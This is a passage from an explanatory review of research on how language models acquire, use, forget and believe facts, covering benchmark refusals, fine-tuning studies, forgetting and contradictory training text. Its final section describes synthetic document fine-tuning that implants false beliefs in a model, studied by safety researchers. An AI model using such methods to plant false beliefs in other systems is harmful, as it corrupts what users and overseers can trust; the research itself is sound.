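The balance between wrong answers and refusals depends at least as much on how a developer trained a particular model as on which developer it was, although Li describes it as characteristic of each developer. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't give a correct answer in tiers 5 to 7, they gave a wrong one rather than refusing 89% to 97% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models did so 11% of the time on average. OpenAI's models ranged from 98% or more for GPT-4.1 to 3% or 4% for the small GPT-5 models.

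Refusals also complicate the results on thinking. Across the 30 models that Li tested with thinking on and off, thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and absent in tier 7, as one would expect if thinking only aids retrieval. However, the effect ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models' refusal rates on tier 5 changed substantially. The average therefore combines better recall with changes in refusal rates, and the two can't be separated using Li's data.

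The flat trend over time could have a similar cause. If newer open-weight models refuse more often, their scores would understate what they have learned. But refusals are unlikely to hide a gain close to the 42 points that the Densing Law predicts. The first version of the paper subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which favored models that refuse over models that guess, and its trend was −0.10 points a month. Without the penalty, the trend was 0.13. Neither method gives credit for facts that a model knows but won't state, so both could have missed a slower improvement.

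The scoring matters far more for Li's most publicized numbers, the estimated sizes of models whose developers don't disclose their size. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. But Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess often and so lose many points on hard questions. Raising their scores flattened the line, so a high score corresponded to a larger model. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed this adjustment and 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revision gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In his reply to them, he conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

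### Which facts models know

Li also looked for properties that predict whether models have learned a particular fact. Citation counts only moderately predict whether models recognize a computer scientist. On average, 7% of models recognized a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized one with at least 10,000. Citations and a related measure, the h-index, together explained about 35% of the variation.

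To explain the rest, Li examined 20 researchers more closely. Every model recognized Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data but is known for the widely used software FlashAttention. Li suggests that tutorials and documentation repeat the names of people behind such tools far more often than citations do. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models also recognized those with unusual names more often than those with common East Asian surnames (45% versus 23%).

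The examples of famous researchers whom models failed to recognize are less reliable. Li's table lists three, but the citation database had credited two of them with work by other people with the same names. The third is Dan Suciu. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the answer key gave his field as programming languages, although his most-cited work is on databases, so models may have lost credit for a correct answer.

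The Wikidata questions give clearer results because two different questions can be about the same kind of thing. Li grouped the subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them.

| Wikipedia languages | Models that know the name | Models that know the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Whether models know a date therefore also depends on the type of subject. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li suggests that bibliographic records often include dates for journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

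He concludes that whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training text states that particular fact together with the right name. He could not count such statements, because most developers don't release their training text, but his conclusion agrees with Gottesman and colleagues' counts in Wikipedia. Differences in this frequency probably explain much of the variation between models of the same size, since developers who choose different training text expose their models to the same fact a different number of times.

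## Teaching a trained model new facts

To teach a model more rare facts, a developer can fine-tune it on text that states them. The model nearly always has room. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of 18,961 medical signs and symptoms, gives each one an identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Specifying one of these identifiers takes about 14 bits, so 800 of them take about 11,400 bits, or about 5,700 parameters at 2 bits each. Yet in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 800 pairs of terms and identifiers, and it learned only 71.9% of them in 20 passes. Each pass showed every pair in five wordings.

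A model may learn to repeat a fact when a prompt matches the training text without being able to answer a question that words the fact differently or use the fact in an inference. Fine-tuning usually achieves repetition well before the other two abilities.

### Order and wording

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models learned to complete these statements, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Released models show the same weakness with real people. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but named the child when given the parent only 33% of the time.

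The training procedure helps explain this failure. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but the loss does not reward making A more probable after B, so the network has to learn the reverse as a separate fact. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that learning who represents a company and which company that person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts.

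A similar failure occurs when each person's biography is worded in only one way, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for two other models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When tested on new wordings of biographies they had trained on, the models reproduced about 3% of the details exactly if training included one biography per person, and 81% to 83% if it included five. Results were nearly as good (78% and 83%) when the number of biographies varied from person to person but averaged five.

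Wang and colleagues explain this by what the model attends to. If a sentence template appears with only a few answers, its words help predict the answer, so the model relies on them. If it appears with many answers, only the name helps, so the model learns to rely on the name, which also appears in new wordings. The explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a one-layer network, but it fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models need a procedure for looking up names before they can store many facts under them.

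Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model on quiz questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't know. They classed a question as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts. The model learned the unknown answers more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it gave more false answers to questions about other facts. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had fitted few of the unknown answers by then. Training on unknown answers may teach a model to state things its parameters don't support, even when it answers other questions.

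### The gap between knowing and using

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured how much worse models are at reasoning from newly learned facts than at repeating them. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, and checked that the models could answer at most 6% of the questions before training. For each fact they wrote one training question, such as which gene is active in the embryo (IGFBP3) or which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). They then tested the models on chaining questions, which require linking facts, such as which drug targets the genes active in the embryo, and on intersection questions about what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

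They define two quantities:

accuracy gap = share of facts recalled − share of test questions answered, at the end of training

time lag = passes needed to answer the test question − passes needed to recall the facts

In the first experiment, each training run used only the facts for one test question and lasted 30 passes. The researchers trained either all the weights or an adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed. The table shows the range of results across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

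| Test question | What was trained | Passes to recall facts | Passes to answer question | Questions answered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Adapter | 9.8–10.9 | 15.0–16.9 | 30–33% |
| Chaining | All weights | 2.1–2.6 | 4.4–7.9 | 30–61% |
| Intersection | Adapter | 5.6–6.3 | 6.8–8.5 | 85–94% |
| Intersection | All weights | 1.9–2.3 | 8.1–14.0 | 89–92% |

The models recalled nearly all the facts, so the accuracy gap on chaining was 39 to 70 points. Intersection questions are much easier because the answer to the test question is also the answer to both training questions. The time lags are approximate because the average for answering excludes runs in which the model never answered reliably, while the average for recall includes them.

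The gap widened when models learned 1,000 facts in one run, which is closer to practical use. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions correctly. On the biomedical questions, larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones of the same family, but the best reached only 18%. Reducing the number of facts made little difference, as long as there were at least 100.

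These models had to answer immediately. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to write out two reasoning steps first, its accuracy on chaining rose from 12% to 39%. That is still surprisingly low for a model that recalls 99.6% of the facts, because the written steps split one hard question into two easy ones. This suggests that the model could recall many of the facts only when the question was worded as it was in training, where each fact appeared in a single question. The scoring may also have lowered the result, because it counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't label it as instructed.

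### Moving a fact to another layer

To find out why the models failed, Dai and colleagues developed a method they call self-patching:

1. Run the chaining question through the model and record the activations at the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one layer, replace the activations at that entity with those recorded at a different layer.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual, and check whether the model now gives the right answer.
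4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, which makes 1,296 pairs in a model with 36 layers.

Self-patching adds no information to the model, so if moving the activations produces the right answer, the model must already have held what it needed. With 1,000 facts per run, self-patching raised accuracy on the biomedical chaining questions from 8–18% to 32–54%, and on the academic ones from 5–8% to 18–31%. The most effective moves copied activations from early or late layers into the middle of the network.

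Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers that the model's existing machinery for combining facts doesn't retrieve facts from. To answer the example, the network must link "embryo" to IGFBP3 and then IGFBP3 to the drug. If it retrieves IGFBP3 only in a late layer, the layers that could perform the second step have already run. Training doesn't correct this, because once the model answers the training questions correctly, the penalty is close to zero and the parameters hardly change.

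They also repeated the scan after each pass. In runs that eventually succeeded, patching with some pair of layers already produced the right answer at the moment of memorization in 73% of cases for one model and 63% for another. Without patching, the models answered only 12% and 5% of the questions correctly at that stage.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. A question counts as recovered if any of the pairs works, so each question gets at least hundreds of attempts. As a control, the researchers inserted activations from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy only to 15–21%. But the control moved activations only between matching layers, so it had at most 36 attempts per question, while self-patching had up to 1,296. Their comparison of positions is more convincing. In runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but never answered the question, patching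 at the entity recovered the answer in 64% of cases, compared with 14% at a random token.

Copying activations from layer 27 back to layer 18 may also help because it sends them through the layers in between a second time, as in a looped model, and looped models are better at combining stored facts. The fact might be stored in a suitable layer, but the network might be too shallow to use it twice. A second pass can't explain why moving activations forward from early layers also helped, since that skips computation.

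Finally, Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method. It adds a second penalty for the difference between the entity's activations in a middle layer and in a later one:

penalty = prediction penalty + λ × |h_middle − h_late|² / |h_late|²

Here h stands for the activations, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 1, accuracy on chaining rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in one Qwen model and from 9.6% to 18.7% in another. It rose by about 2 percentage points in two Llama models, and recall stayed near 98%. The models still failed more than 80% of the chaining questions. In a trial run, pulling layer 18 toward the earlier layer 11 helped as much as pulling layer 11 toward layer 18, so part of the benefit may come from making layers more alike, regardless of which one holds the fact.

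### Rote learning that generalizes

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. The researchers first made models memorize 100 pairs of names for each of five relations. A meaningless token joined the names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", so nothing in the text revealed that the relation here was *mother*. They then trained the models for one pass on half of the pairs, using questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

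After 20 passes of rote learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs. After the second phase, it answered 76% of these questions, all in wordings it had never seen. When the second phase used ten wordings instead of one, it answered 91%. It also answered in German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, although all the training questions were in English. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

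The second phase worked better after more rote learning. For book authors, it brought accuracy on new wordings to only 35% after three passes of rote learning, but to 89% after six. A single pair and a single question were enough to reach about 75% for authors if the model saw them eight times. This is probably because all 100 pairs share one token, so once the model learns that the token means *mother*, it can use every pair it memorized with that token. A change in the token's internal representation supports this explanation. During the second phase, it became more similar to the representations of questions about mothers, but no more similar to those of unrelated questions.

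The scoring is generous, since an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in 50 tokens of output. For new wordings, the average probability of the right name rose only from about 0 to 0.17. Still, the model clearly became able to retrieve associations it had learned by rote.

The two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest, because they mostly test different uses of a fact. Wu and colleagues got their best results on rewording, which requires one lookup, while Dai and colleagues got their worst on chaining, which requires two. Wu and colleagues also got poor results when they tested inferences. After they trained the model on the reverse of some of its memorized pairs to teach reversal, it correctly answered 26% of the reverse questions about the other pairs. It correctly answered 36% of questions that chained two facts (a person's mother, then the mother's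 university). When the facts were in the prompt, the same model scored 100% on reversal and 95% on chaining.

Even the 36% is weak evidence that rote learning helps with chaining. Accuracy was 14% without rote learning and after 5, 10 and 15 passes, then rose to 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version with 100 options, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes.

The one real difference remaining is that Dai and colleagues found that training stops improving a model's use of facts soon after it has memorized them, while Wu and colleagues found that extra memorization helps later. These findings can both be true because further training on the same text has few errors left to correct, but a second phase with new questions creates new errors, and correcting them can connect the stored facts to new wordings. This would also explain why varied wording helps.

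### What predicts success

In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, the best predictor of how easily the model learned a fact was whether it could already sometimes give the right answer. Before fine-tuning, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each identifier 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was right, they said the model had latent knowledge of the pair, even if its usual answer was wrong. It learned these pairs in 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the others, and eventually learned 98% of them, compared with 70% of the others. Pairs it got right in at least a tenth of the attempts took only one pass.

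Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that latent knowledge multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.7. Each additional standard deviation in the number of curated disease annotations for a symptom, which indicates how well researchers have documented it, multiplied the rate by 2.4. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the two numbers aren't on the same scale. A symptom two standard deviations above another in annotations would be learned almost six times as fast. How often a symptom's name appeared in medical articles made no difference, but the frequency of its identifier did. As with Li's founding years, learning depends on how often text states the particular fact, not how often it mentions the subject.

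The researchers repeated the experiment with the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and held back 400 pairs from training. Of the 379 that the model had got wrong, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during training. It couldn't have worked these out from other identifiers, because the identifiers are arbitrary. It already had latent knowledge of nearly all 22, and training on other identifiers had apparently made that knowledge easier to retrieve.

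Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, report that how often a person or place is mentioned best predicts whether a model learns about them. They continued pretraining three models on 9,171 recently revised Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, and after every pass asked ten questions about each person or place. They counted a person or place as learned if the answers contained at least 60% of the right words on average. By this standard, the models learned frequently mentioned people and places, at least for a while, but hardly ever learned rarely mentioned ones.

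The threshold exaggerates this difference. At each model's best point, the average score had risen 3 to 12 points for frequent subjects and 3 to 11 for rare ones. But the rare ones started about 16 points lower, so the same gain took them past 60% less often. In this experiment, a subject's frequency predicted how much a model knew about it before and after training better than it predicted how much the model gained.

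How a model represents what it knows also affects how it learns new facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether models can use facts they already know to generalize new ones. They took a relation that a model knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that the answer for every European place became "crab" and the answer for every Asian place became "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places and then asked it about others. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" should also choose "crab" for Munich if it uses the fact that both are in Europe.

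They then compared how well this worked across 70 relations with two measurements from before fine-tuning. The first was recall, or how often the model named the right continent. The second was how accurately a linear probe, which classifies by a weighted sum of activations, could read the continent from the model's representation of the place. Across 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, success on the new relation had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the probe's accuracy and 0.63 to 0.74 with recall, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The probe's advantage persisted when Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the frequency of the subjects in a large body of training text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

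The high correlation is less surprising given how similar the two tasks are. The probe learns to sort places into groups, and the model later learns to do the same from the same examples, with animals as labels. Recall requires no such sorting. The result therefore doesn't show that linear structure causes facts to become usable, and nobody altered the structure to test this. It does rule out the possibility that the models looked up Munich's continent and then applied the rule "Europe means crab", because recall should then have been the better predictor. The models' wrong answers are further evidence against this. The probe's three likeliest answers accounted for 21.5% of them, against 8.8% expected by chance, while the original model's three likeliest answers accounted for 11.5%, against 7.3%.

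### Falling loss and falling recall

Mousavi and colleagues found that the loss, which developers usually use to judge training, is a poor guide to whether a model is learning facts. In their main experiment, the loss fell steadily while factual recall rose and fell from one pass through the training data to the next. OLMo 7B's recall, for example, peaked after two passes.

To see whether more training would help, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on only the 100 main articles for 100 passes. The loss kept falling and then levelled off. Factual recall peaked between the third and fifth passes, then fell sharply and stayed low. Scores on unrelated multiple-choice questions dropped sharply within the first five to ten passes.

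The falling loss shows that the model was getting better at predicting the text, so it seems unlikely that it was losing the facts in it. It may have memorized the articles word for word while losing the ability to answer questions about them. Developers had fine-tuned these chat models to follow instructions, and 100 passes through encyclopedia text could easily undo that. The drop on unrelated questions supports this explanation. Mousavi and colleagues point instead to changes in the parts of the network involved in recall, most of which training replaced after the first pass, but their test can't distinguish a lost fact from a lost ability to answer.

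### Forgetting that training can undo

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines that distinction and finds that brief training on a few old examples can bring back knowledge that a model seems to have lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, describe a case in which old facts come back without any old examples.

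Researchers trained a small network on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They randomly split the possible values of each attribute, such as hometown, into two halves and assigned one half to each group. Once the network had learned everyone's attributes, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose attributes all came from the second group's half. Recall of the second group declined slowly, while recall of the first group collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as the network learned the new people, and then slowly declined.

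A made-up example illustrates the collapse. Suppose the network scores possible hometowns for a woman in the first group, and gives Boston, the correct answer, 9 points, Denver 4 and Lyon 3. Boston and Denver are in the first half of the list and Lyon is in the second. Since all the new people come from second-half cities, training quickly adds 8 points to every city in that half, whoever the question is about. Lyon now has the highest score, 11. But Boston still leads Denver by 5, so the network hasn't lost its information about her. Subtracting the 8 points from the second-half cities would restore the right answer.

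Palit and colleagues derive this from a simplified memory in which every fact has a key, a list of numbers that identifies it:

key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to this fact)

Sentences such as "The hometown of … is …" are similar whoever they are about, so α is well above zero. Correcting an error on one new fact changes the network's response to every key similar to that fact's key. At first, the errors on the new facts all indicate that the answer should be in the second half, while the parts specific to each fact mostly cancel out. Each old fact therefore moves by about α times the average error, so the old facts all shift in the same direction and keep their positions relative to one another.

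The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every modern language model that rescales activations to a fixed size. When the shared part grows, normalization shrinks the part specific to each fact. This does no harm while the network's specific predictions about new people are wrong. Once it has learned their hometowns, shrinking the specific part makes its predictions worse, so training reduces the shared part again. Versions of the simplified memory without normalization never recovered the old facts. Smaller changes to individual facts accumulate throughout training and cause the slow decline at the end.

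The researchers tested the explanation by subtracting the average change from the scores of the first group. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They then tracked 422 facts that OLMo 2 1B, a released model, could already recall. Fine-tuning it on facts about invented people again made recall of those 422 facts collapse and partly recover. When they instead used 1,415 facts about real products and their manufacturers, recall collapsed and did not recover. They suggest that the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not reverse it.

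In both cases, most of the old facts were still in the model. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each connecting one input pattern to one output pattern. Palit and colleagues largely restored recall of the old facts by removing the largest component from the change to every matrix, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on new facts was the same.

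This is good evidence that some forgetting is only a loss of access, though it comes from a single released model, and the invented people differ from the real products in more than one way. Loss of access may also explain why Lu and colleagues' model reproduced none of its longitudes after training on book authors. Authors' names look nothing like longitudes, so a shared shift could have hidden the longitudes. The loss in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment was probably more lasting. At some point in training, their model gave wrong answers for 24 of the 43 gene identifiers it had known. The old and new answers were all identifiers of the same form, which resembles the second group in the small network, whose facts eroded individually.

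### Rewriting, replay and the prompt

If models need varied text to make use of a fact, a developer with only one document can have another model write more. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started with 265 articles and stories containing about 1.3 million tokens. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each one, then wrote new passages about how they relate to one another. This produced about 455 million tokens, or some 350 for each original token. After training on the new passages, Llama 3 8B answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without being able to consult them, up from 39%. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered its score.

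Rewriting can also address reversal. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on a set of statements with putting the same statements in its prompt. On reversed questions, the model was almost always right with the statements in the prompt and almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers then had the model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt and added those inferences to the training text, which greatly improved the fine-tuned model. This works because the model can already reverse a fact in its prompt, and training on the added text stores the result.

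To prevent forgetting, developers often use replay, which mixes some old text into the new training data. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, methods that only penalize large changes to the weights slow forgetting but don't change how much the model eventually forgets, whereas even a small share of replay does. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results suggest that the benefit can be large for facts included in the mix. The gene identifiers their model already knew were about a tenth as likely to be lost at any given stage if they were among the training examples. Replay can't cover everything a large model knows, however, and a fact outside the mix benefits only if training on the replayed text also corrects the change that affected it, as it would if the same shift had affected many facts.

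The most reliable remedy is to supply the fact in the prompt instead of changing the parameters. Mousavi and colleagues tested this with their revised Wikipedia articles. For each model, the table shows the number of people and places, out of 100, for which its answers passed the 60% threshold. "Best trained version" is the highest result any of their training methods reached at any point.

| Model | Before training | Best trained version | Article found by search | Right article supplied |
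|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 17 | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Llama 8B | 36 | 43 | 51 | 73 |
| Llama 1B | 12 | 23 | 39 | 52 |

Every model did better with the right article in the prompt than after any amount of training. When a search program had to find the text among all the articles, the two Llama models still did better than after training, but OLMo did worse. The benefit of putting text in the prompt therefore depends on how well the search works, and the model has to read the text again for every question.

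## What models believe when the training text is contradictory or false

Most of the facts in the fine-tuning experiments were new to the model, so little in its parameters contradicted them. But ordinary training text often gives several answers to the same question. To find out which answer a model gives after training, researchers write the training text themselves, so they know which claims are true and how often each appears. When they say that a model "believes" a claim, they mean only that it behaves as if the claim were true.

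### One rule or thousands of exceptions

Predicting text could favor true answers even though the loss doesn't reward truth. Correct answers to mathematics problems are compressible, whereas careless mistakes follow no rule, so a model has to store them one by one. Correct answers should lose this advantage if the wrong answers also follow a single rule. Krestnikov tested both predictions in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). He released the paper in March 2026 and later withdrew several claims, so the results here come from the revised version.

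A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the text with scattered errors, the program inserted a random mistake, such as 2x + 11. In the text with coherent errors, it applied the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of a type. That rule gives 2x + 5 for this problem.

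The program could choose from about 12 scattered errors per problem. Recording each choice takes about 3.6 bits, or about 18,000 bits for all 5,000 problems, while a false rule fits in one short line.

### Counting every wrong answer

If half the texts about a problem are correct and the other half contain four different errors in equal numbers, a model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. A researcher who compares the correct answer with any one error will find it four times as likely, even though the model does not distinguish true statements from false ones. This ratio grows if the incorrect half is divided equally among more kinds of error.

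Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, as it should be for a model that only copies frequencies. The difficulty arises in his experiment even though each problem appears with only one error, because a model that hasn't memorized that error spreads its probability over all the errors the program might have made.

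The table shows results, in percent, for models he trained from scratch. In the last three columns, 50 would mean no preference, but only the two share columns measure preference fairly.

| Parameters | Correct answer beats the error in the text (scattered errors) | Share of correct answer (scattered errors) | Share of correct answer (coherent errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
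| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

With scattered errors, the largest model favored correct answers by 9 points rather than the 37 that the pairwise comparison suggests. Small models give some probability to wrong answers they have never seen, so their very low shares don't show a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on a related set of problems without any errors, it gave the correct answers a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the model with 86 million.

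He found a similar preference in a second set of texts, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. It was already present at 12 million parameters (57.6%), reached 59.4% at 86 million, and was between 54.5% and 56.8% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

Coherent errors produced no such preference at any size. The shares in the table are a little below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 47% to 49%, and in the larger models 49% to 51%. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones, the smallest model followed the majority, preferring the false solution for 72% of problems when 60% of the texts were false and for 90% when 80% were. A pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one possible error. The models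 also did not favor original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which a program had replaced names consistently, such as every "France" with "Japan".

Scattered errors do less harm than a share near 50% suggests. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text will still be right in the example above if it always gives its most likely answer, because 0.5 is more than 0.125. This works as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors, but only 35.5% after training with coherent ones.

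### What happened to the compression hypothesis

The first version of the paper claimed that models favor truth more strongly when the errors take more bits to describe. Its main evidence was an experiment in which the false answer to each problem of a given type followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's win rate from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the increase came entirely from splitting the false answers between two rules, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

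Krestnikov then tried single false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If the storage that errors require were decisive, the correct answer's share should have risen with the number of constants, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. He now describes compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism he has measured.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because at 2 bits per parameter even the smallest model could store about 7 million bits, hundreds of times the 18,000 needed for the errors. A more likely explanation is that every correct solution trains the model on the same rules, while learning one scattered error doesn't help it predict the others.

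Whether a model can predict the errors does seem to matter. In one experiment on larger models, each false answer was the correct product plus one of ten stored numbers, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 55% to 57% for random errors. This doesn't prove that the models came to prefer the false answers, because the lower share could also mean that their arithmetic was less certain. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the false answer in the text.

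### Sources that agree with other texts

Krestnikov kept the style of his texts the same, but real documents differ in style and source, which often indicate how reliable a document is. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. One version of a person's details might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel, with five wordings of each. The researchers then checked which version the model gave the higher probability in a plain statement. This comparison is fair because each detail had only two versions.

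The model favored the newspaper's version over the novel's 63.9% of the time and over a social media post's 60.7% of the time. It favored correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. It favored the newspaper's version over the novel's just as often when the test statements were written like a novel, so it wasn't simply matching styles. In one family of models, larger models favored newspapers more strongly.

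To test where this preference comes from, Li and colleagues attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies, most of which agreed with the first group. The model then favored the first group's details about the other people too, although it had no additional evidence about them. With the same method, the preference for newspaper style disappeared when the additional biographies agreed equally often with the newspapers and the novels, and reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novels.

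Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect on learning itself. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model trained on statements of who each alias stood for, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
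2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The loss on both kinds of statement was almost the same, so the model had learned to predict them almost equally well but used the ones tagged reliable more when answering. The difference in accuracy was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

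When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on statements with a third tag, which it had not seen in the first stage, than on those with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to rely on the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain it. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one.

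In both studies, "reliable" means that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. If most of that text had been wrong, the same process would have favored sources that repeat the error.

### Documents from a false world

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to overturn what a model had already learned. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts one at a time, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. AI safety researchers want to do this partly to test how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation.

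Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description of a world where the fact is true, including the fact's causes and consequences. Another model writes about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, then revises them. The researchers fine-tune the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents contain about 20 million tokens, so the model sees a fact far more often than the roughly 1,000 times used to fill the small models in the capacity experiments.

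Slocum and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One put the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts written by Claude. The other, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights to replace one association with another. They tested how deeply the model believed a fact in three ways:

- **Use in related reasoning.** The model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentions the false temperature, but the answers depend on it.
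- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Probes tested whether the model's activations for the false statement resembled those for true statements.

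Models edited with AlphaEdit did badly on all three. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which suits single associations better than detailed stories. Models with the false fact in the prompt used it in related tasks but often stopped asserting it when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents did best, though the results, summarized in the table, depended on the kind of fact. The last column comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stricter probe that searched for any direction separating the false facts from true ones.

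| Kind of false fact | Example | Used and defended by the model | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Missed all |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Missed 3 of 5 |
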